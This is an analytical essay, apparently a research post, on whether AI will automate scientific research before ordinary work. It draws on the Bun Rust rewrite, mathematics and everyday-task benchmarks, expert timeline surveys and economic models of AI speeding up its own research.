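Jarred Sumner's work on Bun shows what notes and teams can achieve when a project has a clear test of success. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and Sumner, its creator, now works there. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating it from the programming language Zig to Rust, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. *The Rustification of Bun* quotes his estimate that a small team would have needed a full year, during which it would have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features. The agents took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices.

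The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the main stages. Sumner divided the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of the code. They translated all 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, and each change had to pass two reviews meant to find faults. The finished translation didn't compile, so the computer couldn't turn it into a working program, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. Anthropic then began using the new version in Claude Code, its programming tool, which Sumner says started 10 percent faster on Linux. He says hardly anyone noticed any other change. Willison found signs of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code, which is some outside confirmation that the port was good enough for real use.

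This is an impressive result, even if Sumner's estimate of a year is too high. But most of it was not one long task in METR's sense, because different agents could translate different files and the compiler listed the remaining errors. The agents could also answer almost any question about what the new version of Bun should do by checking the old one. Sumner did some of the learning himself, reorganising the agents when they worked too slowly.

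Some research has the same structure. Mathematicians can divide a long proof into hundreds of smaller statements and write each one in a form that lets a computer reject any mistake. Agents may soon do such projects alone, no matter how many months the work would take people. But most research has no old version to copy. A translation error in Bun might show up within hours, while a wrong assumption in the second month of a biology project might not show up until the ninth. The team might then have to change the goal as well as the method.

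Ordinary jobs differ just as much. Someone who runs a business can't start afresh with each customer the way a call-centre worker can. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) counts AI's continued difficulty running a business among the year's main evidence about timelines.

The lack of continual learning probably holds back the automation of office work more than that of AI research. Most of what an AI researcher needs to remember is already in files, whereas an office manager learns much of her job from conversations that nobody writes down. Keeping a long project on course is probably harder in research. An office manager's colleagues will complain within days if she is working on the wrong thing, but a researcher can spend a year on a bad idea before anyone can tell her so.

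## Progress on scientific and everyday tasks from 2024 to 2026

If machines automate science first, they should produce expert-level research while still failing at ordinary remote work. If they take over ordinary work first, they should become reliable office workers before they contribute much to research. If they acquire judgment last, they should do well at most ordinary work and on problems that people set for them, but badly in research where they have to decide what to ask.

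The table compares results on scientific tasks with results on tasks that ordinary people or freelancers can do.

| Test | What the AI had to do | Date | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific* | | | |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve about 50 research-level problems with known answers | July 2025 | About 5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | The same, after Epoch AI fixed errors in the problems | September 2026 | 97.6% |
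| FrontierMath Erdős | Settle 68 open problems, with one attempt, $300 and 72 hours for each | September 2026 | 2 of 68 |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Settle about 4,000 problems under OpenAI's own conditions | October 2026 | 372 groups of results |
| *Everyday* | | | |
| Remote Labor Index | Deliver freelance projects that a client would accept | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Finish tasks in ordinary computer programs, with no credit for partial success | June 2026 | 20.6% |
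| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games without instructions | September 2026 | 63% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |
| Household robotics | Do real household tasks | 2026 | 12% |

The percentages in different rows aren't directly comparable because each test's makers chose its difficulty. It is more useful to compare the tasks by what people can do. Few professional mathematicians could solve many Tier 4 problems, while almost anyone can load a dishwasher.

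### Problems with known answers

Every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4 has an answer that a program can check. GPT-5 Pro solved 13 percent of them in autumn 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38 percent, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of them. Mistakes in the original problems may have lowered the early scores slightly, but not enough to explain much of the rise.

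OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 problems, so its models could have an unfair advantage. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the 20 problems OpenAI had not seen (55 percent) than on the 28 it had (25 percent). This is the opposite of what an unfair advantage would produce, although the sample is small and the comparison doesn't include Astra.

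First Proof comes closer to real mathematics than tests that check only final answers, because it asks for proofs. In its first round, Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished problems. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that all the models together solved about eight, but says that they also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Their attempted proofs sometimes contained a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. In the second round, in June 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five problems right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026).

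### Problems nobody had solved

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, had listed these problems as open only because he didn't know about those papers.

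Ten months later, OpenAI announced ten real advances by Astra on long-standing problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

Announcements like these don't show how often the models fail. To measure that, Epoch AI and Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open, favouring the most difficult and interesting. They stated each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The model had no internet access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers. It succeeded only if it wrote a complete Lean proof or disproof.

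Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. It also describes less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought the total cost to more than $220,000 and in which Astra solved three more problems. Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at the five problems it solved, and failed in all 172 attempts at the others. If success had been mostly luck, the solutions would have been spread over more problems. Repetition therefore helped with a few problems within Astra's reach but not with the others, which counts against the argument that a machine can make up for a lack of skill by trying more often.

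The same model solved nearly 98 percent of the Tier 4 problems but 3 percent of these, so its high score on solved problems was a poor guide to its success on unsolved ones. The requirement to write proofs in Lean explains part of the difference. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines because it had to include a proof of a deep result missing from Lean's library. Some of Astra's attempts may have reached their spending limit while it was writing up a correct idea in Lean.

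By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large collection that OpenAI published that month.

### The October manuscripts

OpenAI's collection contains 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Some problems needed far more. In September the company had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The Next Web reports that this took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, or roughly a century of continuous work for one agent.

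OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, sorted into 372 groups, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group settles one problem, the model solved about 9 percent of them. The mathematician Terence Tao had described this approach months earlier, in remarks quoted by Noahpinion. He said AI can sweep through a thousand problems and solve the easiest, whereas people usually work on one hard problem for months. A 9 percent success rate is excellent for someone who can try thousands of problems but doesn't help someone who needs a particular one solved.

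OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a sign error, and the other two relied on it. The company also revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and considered seven relevant, but only one of the seven had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

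Lean proofs cover about 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's collection of 700 AI mathematical works. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT says he expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable. He also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the proofs that no computer has checked.

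There is some support for his optimism. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how a checking tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the preprints' main conclusions survived. But AI reviewers can't yet be trusted to find such mistakes. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong with the repaired version. OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof.

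### What a proof checker can't check

Even a Lean proof can mislead. Lean checks that the proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement expresses the intended theorem, and people often get this wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people wrote 50 theorem statements in Lean by hand and reviewed them, and AI models then found mistakes in 11. A public library of 3,604 such statements, from which Epoch AI took 50 of its 68 Erdős problems, has needed 511 corrections.

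Checking the statements is much less work than reading a whole proof. In an example from *LeanReviewBench* (2026), the main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results, and a tool picks out 14 of them for a person to inspect. Mathematics therefore remains much easier to check than most research, but the checking is not fully automatic.

A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in Lean doesn't match the paper it came with, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

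A formally proved statement can also fall short of the result people wanted. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, "exists" in a precise mathematical sense. Proving existence is part of another famous prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objected that the problem's official description explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI had proved. His tone is hostile, but the wording he quotes supports him. A proof checker could not have caught this because the fault was in the choice of statement to prove.

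### Who chose the questions

Nobody knows the answer to an open Erdős problem, but Erdős had already judged the question worth asking. AI success on such problems is therefore consistent with the view that machines will acquire judgment last.

Choosing which problems to attempt may have been much of the work behind Astra's ten mathematical results. After OpenAI published them, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said that the public Claude Fable had reproduced about half within 24 hours, working alone with a generic prompt and no internet (eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*). This was not a controlled comparison, and knowing which problems can be solved is a useful hint. But if Fable could already have solved these problems, they remained unsolved partly because nobody had asked it to solve them. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics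 Problems* makes a similar point.

The October manuscripts could be evidence in the other direction. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself. These questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model can already generate problems that experts consider legitimate. That would still fall short of research taste, since Buzzard considered only seven of his 30 manuscripts relevant and OpenAI's staff decided which results were significant enough to publish.

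It is also uncertain how much of the Navier–Stokes work was the model's own. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on related problems, accused OpenAI of having had access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Until the company publishes more about how its models worked, these results are better evidence that AI can find proofs than that it can run a research programme.

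### Everyday tasks

The weakest results on everyday tasks are also the oldest. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 real freelance projects, such as animations, building plans and data analysis. People then judged whether a reasonable client would have accepted the AI's version. In October 2025 the best agent passed on six, or 2.5 percent. Models have improved greatly since then, so this score can't fairly be compared with mathematics results from September 2026. But GPT-5 Pro was already solving 13 percent of the research mathematics problems in Tier 4 around October 2025.

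OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents can operate ordinary programs. In June 2026, the best agent finished 20.6 percent of the tasks. OpenAI later reported a score of 72.6 percent, but the two figures aren't comparable, so agents didn't necessarily improve that much. Scores on tests like this one depend heavily on how success is counted. An agent that did three quarters of every task would score zero if only finished tasks counted, but 75 percent with partial credit.

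ARC-AGI-3 is the main exception to the pattern of failure. Its games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but the best model scored about half a percent when the test came out in March 2026. In September, Astra scored 63 percent with the standard software the test's makers use to compare models, and 99.9 percent with software that included OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a game. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said in a statement on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

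The standard setup is more useful for comparing models, but the other setup gives better evidence of what Astra can do with suitable help. The size of the difference suggests that much of the difficulty was in keeping track of earlier events.

The robots' poor record at housework matters only if "general" AI must do physical tasks.

The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave two models in 2025 cover a wider range of human abilities. Each is out of ten:

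| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Recalling facts accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Seeing | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

AI systems improved a great deal at mathematics, but also at understanding speech, which people use all day and few scientific problems require. Their memory hardly improved. Judging by ARC-AGI-3, Astra would surely beat GPT-5 at reasoning about new problems, but without continual learning it might not store memories much better. A proof that takes a few hours needs far less long-term memory than an office job, which may explain why machines could reach expert level in mathematics first. But that gives no reason to expect them to manage a five-year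 drug study before they manage an office.

### Science or easily checked work

Mathematics is unusually easy to check, so the table may be misleading about science in general. eWeek reports that Gary Marcus, reacting to Astra, praised the results but pointed out that neither cancer research nor most everyday decisions provide such right-or-wrong feedback.

To separate the two explanations, we need scientific tasks that are hard to check and everyday tasks that are easy to check. The evidence includes a few of each:

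| | Cheap practice and automatic checks | Slow practice or no automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific | Mathematics: hundreds of new results | Open-ended AI research: agents wrote two papers, and reviewers rejected both |
| Everyday | Programming: AI writes most of Anthropic's code. Unfamiliar games: 63% or 99.9% | Freelance projects: 2.5% in 2025. Housework: 12% |

Both entries on the left are strong and both on the right are weak, whether or not the work is scientific. Programming, for example, is an ordinary job that millions of people do, and AI has learned it about as quickly as it has learned mathematics. How easily work can be checked therefore explains these results better than whether it is scientific.

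Ease of checking doesn't explain everything. A script can often check whether an agent has filled in a spreadsheet correctly, yet agents failed at most of OSWorld 2.0 in June. It is also easy to see whether a robot has emptied a dishwasher, but a robot can't practise a million times overnight. AI apparently improves very fast only at tasks that are both easy to check and easy to practise many times. The table also has few entries, and games are a poor substitute for ordinary work. A stronger test would compare many jobs that differ only in how easily someone can check the result.

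High scores overstate how useful AI is for both scientific and everyday tasks. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of finding and using security flaws, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt without past flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Tasks still had to be as short as about 15 minutes for OpenAI's agents to succeed 80 percent of the time without help. In mathematics, experts have to read what the model writes. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that some of the October manuscripts were "AI slop", and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

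Of the three predictions, the one about judgment fits the scientific results best. AI does extremely well on precisely stated problems, but in 2026 it still did badly at deciding which approach to pursue and when to give up. However, the prediction is also that AI will learn almost everything else before judgment, and in 2026 it still couldn't reliably do freelance work, office work or housework, so it may lack several other abilities too.

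The science-first prediction came true in mathematics, where AI settled problems that had defeated experts for decades while it still struggled with routine computer work. Mathematicians still have to choose problems and interpret the answers. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing quoted in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), expects mathematicians' work to shift towards setting directions and judging which ideas are deep. The prediction hasn't come true in biology or medicine, which have nothing comparable to a proof checker.

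The prediction that ordinary work will be automated before science fits this progress worst, since programming is the only ordinary office job in which AI has advanced as far as it has in mathematics. The prediction could still be right about full automation, because solving problems is only part of a mathematician's job, and AI has made neither mathematicians nor accountants unnecessary. But AI would have to catch up in ordinary work, and the jobs that are still hard for AI are mostly ones in which practice is slow or success is hard to measure.

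## What surveys and forecasts say about the order

Many surveys have asked experts when machines will match people, but few have also asked when machines will take over research. The main exception is AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version of the results, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2025. The researchers expected machines to take over AI research before or after general human-level AI, depending on which of their answers one compares.

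### Two dates for nearly the same event

AI Impacts described general AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor exists when machines could perform every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases, AI Impacts asked when this would be possible, not when employers would do it, and told respondents to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

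Each respondent gave three points, for example the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of the event. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. The table shows when the average curve reached 50 percent. The dates for single tasks come from the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). The published paper shows the dates for single occupations only on a chart, where the date for AI researchers is later than the date for surgeons and both are after 2050.

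| Milestone | Asked about as | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a machine-learning study | Task | 2035 |
| Replace truck drivers | Occupation | About 2035 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | Task | 2040 |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a good paper | Task | 2042 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | Task | 2045 |
| HLMI | Every task | 2047 |
| Solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics | Task | 2050 |
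| Replace surgeons | Occupation | After 2050 |
| Replace AI researchers | Occupation | After surgeons |
| Full automation of labor | Every occupation | 2116 |

These dates can't all be right, because machines that could do every task in 2047 could also do AI research then. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi wondered whether respondents really thought AI would become better than people at everything and the world would then "sit on that for several generations".

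Part of the explanation is that different people answered the two questions. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 for full automation of labor, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions on average. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, which is much too consistent to be luck.

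The wording and order of the questions probably matter more. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The others first gave dates for four occupations and named a job they expected to be among the last automated, which may have made them think about the hardest cases. The preprint suggests that people may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may estimate when employers will actually use the machines, despite the instruction not to.

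The gap may also arise because respondents think of a job as more than its tasks. A machine might be able to do each of an office manager's tasks on request but not keep the office running for a year. If so, the later date partly reflects how hard it is for machines to carry out long projects and learn on the job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap.

Averaging the forecasts also pushes the date for full automation later, because opinions about it are divided. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that many respondents put the probability of full automation by 2080 and 2100 near zero, while many others put it near 100 percent. If 30 percent of people think something will practically never happen, the average can't reach 50 percent until everyone else's average reaches 71 percent. The average curve for full automation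 doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of the same one. He pools the answers and uses medians, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. Pooling gives a fairer summary of how uncertain the field is, but the respondents still disagree. The middle half of them gave chances from 1 to 60 percent for 2048.

Two other results suggest that the earlier date is closer to what the researchers believed. The researchers estimated how much of the distance to human level their own areas of AI had covered since they started work. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, or by 2042. Some of them were also asked to suppose that HLMI already existed. Their median estimate was a 60 percent chance that machines would be *vastly* better than people at all professions within 30 years. That standard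 is harder to meet than full automation of labor, yet 30 years is much shorter than the 69 years between 2047 and 2116.

The order the survey seems to imply depends on which date is compared with the one for AI researchers, and neither comparison is good evidence. General AI comes first if the date is 2047, the one for HLMI. Readers may never see the other date, since six of the seven papers Adamczewski found that cited a date from the survey gave only the one for HLMI. AI research comes first if the date is 2116, the one for automating every occupation, but that result was guaranteed because "AI researcher" is itself an occupation.

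### The jobs that AI researchers expected to last longest

Comparing answers that the same people gave to questions in the same form is safer. The respondents who were asked about occupations expected machines to be able to replace retail salespeople first, then truck drivers, then surgeons, and finally AI researchers, at least 15 years after truck drivers.

Of these respondents, 91 named a computer or mathematical job as among the last to be automated, and 77 named a job in the life, physical and social sciences. The next most common categories were healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, media and sport (39).

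The answers about single tasks show a similar pattern. The researchers gave 33 of 39 tasks, including folding laundry and answering a bank's telephones, at least an even chance of being possible within ten years. The other six were wiring a house and five scientific tasks: discovering the physical laws of a virtual world by experiment, replicating a machine-learning study, carrying out a new one, proving publishable theorems and solving a famous open problem.

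This is the best survey evidence about the order, and it favours the views that ordinary work comes first or that judgment comes last, but it is still fairly weak. Four occupations are a small sample. AI researchers know what is difficult about their own job and may imagine a salesperson's job as simpler than it is. They had also just been thinking about their own profession when they had to name one that would last.

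Survey respondents were also not very sure when AI researchers would be replaced. AI Impacts reports that the expected date moved a quarter of a century earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, only fourteen months apart. Among respondents who were given a probability and asked by what year it would be reached, nearly one in ten left the question about AI researchers blank, more than for any other question.

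The researchers expected AI to write a good machine-learning paper by 2042 but to replace AI researchers only after 2050. The paper-writing task supplied a one-sentence research question, while an AI that replaced researchers would have to find its own questions. The gap would make sense if choosing questions is especially hard for machines, but the researchers may also have given later dates to anything described as an occupation.

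### Surveys and forecasts since 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu, the analysis covered 1,580 respondents, who expected HLMI by 2042 and full automation of labor by 2098. Both dates were earlier than in the previous survey, but still 56 years apart. Portfolio.hu gives no new date for AI researchers.

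Only 10 percent of the people AI Impacts invited to take its survey responded in 2024. AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it took its names. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. University researchers were more sceptical than those at the leading companies that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. If company staff also expect AI research to be automated sooner, a survey that mostly misses them will give a later date for it than a representative survey would, which could affect the order the results suggest.

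*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in spring 2026 from its panel of AI experts and from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The median expert forecast general AI in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. General AI here means a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

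These dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it had. Multiplying that by the 50 percent chance of arrival by 2050 under this assumption gives about 40 percent, so without the assumption the median date would be later. This is a rough estimate, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

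Forecasts of what the panel itself will say can also be misread. In an earlier survey, the average expert predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and changed the wording after a critic objected. The two can differ greatly. If every expert were certain that exactly 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid", they would put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero.

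By the panel's definition, a general AI could do AI research and mathematics, so the forecast date for general AI is only the latest date by which those fields could be automated. The same is true of forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, if its "general AI system" could do everything an expert does at a desk. Grace and colleagues note that the median date for general AI on Metaculus fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. In July 2026, the site's list of questions showed a date of October 2032.

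Other studies date only one of the two events, or neither. Epoch AI's 2024 interviews with AI researchers were about automating their own work, and the CSET workshop also focused on AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of the effects of such automation, in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 percent for AI forecasting experts and 8 percent for superforecasters. Forecasters raised their estimate to 18 percent if AI could do month-long research projects better than people. These were presumably the superforecasters, since the experts had already given 20 percent.

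*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic forecast for ordinary work. Experienced workers evaluated AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in spring 2024 to more than 70 percent by autumn 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 AI will do most text-based tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88 to 97 percent of the time.

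That would not mean that AI could do most office jobs by 2030. In October 2025, AI was still failing at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, even though it was already succeeding at more than 70 percent of these smaller tasks. But Mertens and colleagues also found that AI usually improves at many kinds of task together, rather than jumping ahead at just a few. If this is true of research too, automated science and general AI could arrive close together, and their order would matter less.

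AI 2027 is unusual in dating both events, and it puts them within months of each other in 2027. It also expects AI research to be automated before most other jobs, the opposite of what AI Impacts' respondents expected. This order depends heavily on the assumption that automated research will rapidly speed up AI progress, so it isn't independent evidence for that assumption.

### How forecasts about science have turned out

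The researchers' largest apparent error so far concerns mathematics. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve one of the seven by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 percent.

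In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. If the proof holds and the model found it without human help, the solution came 24 years before the date in the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts specified that people should give no further input, and two mathematicians accuse OpenAI of having used their ideas.

A single early success doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, because someone who sees an even chance by 2050 should also see some chance by 2026. But AI has also proved hundreds of new theorems, and the researchers had forecast 2045 for theorems worthy of top journals. AI hasn't fully met that standard, which also requires it to come up with the theorems and to do all this routinely. Still, it is much closer than most people would expect 19 years before the date.

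OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the researchers changed many of their forecasts. Grace and colleagues compared the answers of people who gave years for fixed probabilities, after discarding the most extreme answers. The forecast date for AI to write a bestselling novel or story moved about six years earlier, and the date for it to replace AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier. The date for it to prove publishable theorems hardly moved. The researchers apparently took ChatGPT as evidence about writing and about their own jobs, but not about mathematics, where AI went on to make some of its fastest progress.

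Forecasts have been wrong in the other direction too. Of 18 tasks AI Impacts asked about in 2016, 15 had expected dates that had moved later by the 2022 and 2023 surveys. People had apparently been too optimistic about those tasks, or had come to understand them better. Small changes to the questions can also change the answers a lot. People asked for the year by which HLMI would have an even chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while those asked for the chance of HLMI by a given year gave answers that put it 34 years away.

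More recent forecasts also seem to underestimate AI. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to check, so experts could underestimate progress on those tasks and still be right about the rest of research.

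These errors are a reason to put less weight on the order AI researchers gave in 2023. They expected AI to fold laundry and wire a house before it could prove publishable theorems, but by late 2026 it was much better at theorems than at housework. The researchers were probably wrong to put mathematics so near the end. They may have been right to put their own profession there, since it also requires choosing questions and deciding when to give up. They forecast that AI would need until 2042 to turn a one-sentence question into a good machine-learning paper. That date could still be much too late, but reviewers rejected both papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote in 2026.

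## How soon general AI would follow automated AI research

If AI companies automate their own research first, general AI could follow within months or only after many years. The gap depends on how much research remains and how fast the automated researchers do it. The AI 2027 forecasters expected 95 years of work to remain at the human pace. That work would take less than a year at 100 times the human pace, but 19 years at five times.

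### When research speeds itself up

Economists describe AI progress with a model that they first used for technology in general. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that when *A* doubles, a company gets the same abilities from half the computing power. Let *R* be research effort. Then *A* grows at a rate proportional to

*R*^λ / *A*^β.

The exponent λ is how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes software improve twice as fast. The exponent β is how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The model works like this:

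1. While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy chips. If *R* stopped growing, progress would slow down, because each improvement makes the next one harder.
2. Once AI does the research, better software also means more research. In the simplest case, doubling *A* lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*.
3. Replacing *R* with *A* in the formula gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ − β).
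4. If λ is greater than β, growth keeps speeding up. If λ is smaller, growth slows down, even though AI does all the work.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5. When software becomes four times as efficient, AI does four times as much research, but improvements are twice as hard to find, so the growth rate doubles. If β is 1.5 instead, improvements are eight times as hard to find, and the growth rate halves.

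The outcome therefore depends on whether the ratio λ/β is above 1. When progress is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI's estimates include about 1.4 for computer vision and 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought settled on 1.2, but considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible.

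These differences matter a great deal. The table shows what the model implies if λ is 1 and software efficiency is tripling each year when AI takes over:

| λ/β | Progress after AI takes over | Time until progress is ten times faster | Gain in software efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Slows down | Never | |
| 1 | Continues at the same pace | Never | |
| 1.2 | Speeds up | 4.9 years | 1,000,000 times |
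| 1.9 | Speeds up | 1.7 years | 130 times |
| 3.6 | Speeds up | 1.1 years | 24 times |

If AI also doubled the pace of research as soon as it took over, these times would halve. A large enough initial speedup could produce general AI quickly even if progress then slowed.

The best-known argument for a short gap is in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which Chan, Winter and colleagues published on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of today's AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress happening in months or less. They point out that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

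The journalist 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, reports that the paper relies on studies of three areas of AI research, which put λ/β between about 1.2 and 1.9. From these studies, it estimates that progress would become ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation. This is close to the table's result for a ratio of 1.9, but with a ratio of 1.2, progress would have to start much faster to reach that speed in the same time.

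The estimate assumes that nothing blocks the process, according to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). Training time might block it, because a large model takes three months or more to train. At ten times today's pace, about two and a half years' worth of progress would have to happen during a single training run. Companies would have to shorten the runs or find ways to improve models without starting again. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) focuses on how long each cycle of AI improving AI takes, and argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. But progress could fall far short of that and still produce general AI quickly.

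Chan, Winter and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, according to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos*. They don't claim that an explosion has begun. Their estimate is best read as what would follow if AI could do all the research and past returns continued, and both conditions are uncertain.

### A million researchers and the same chips

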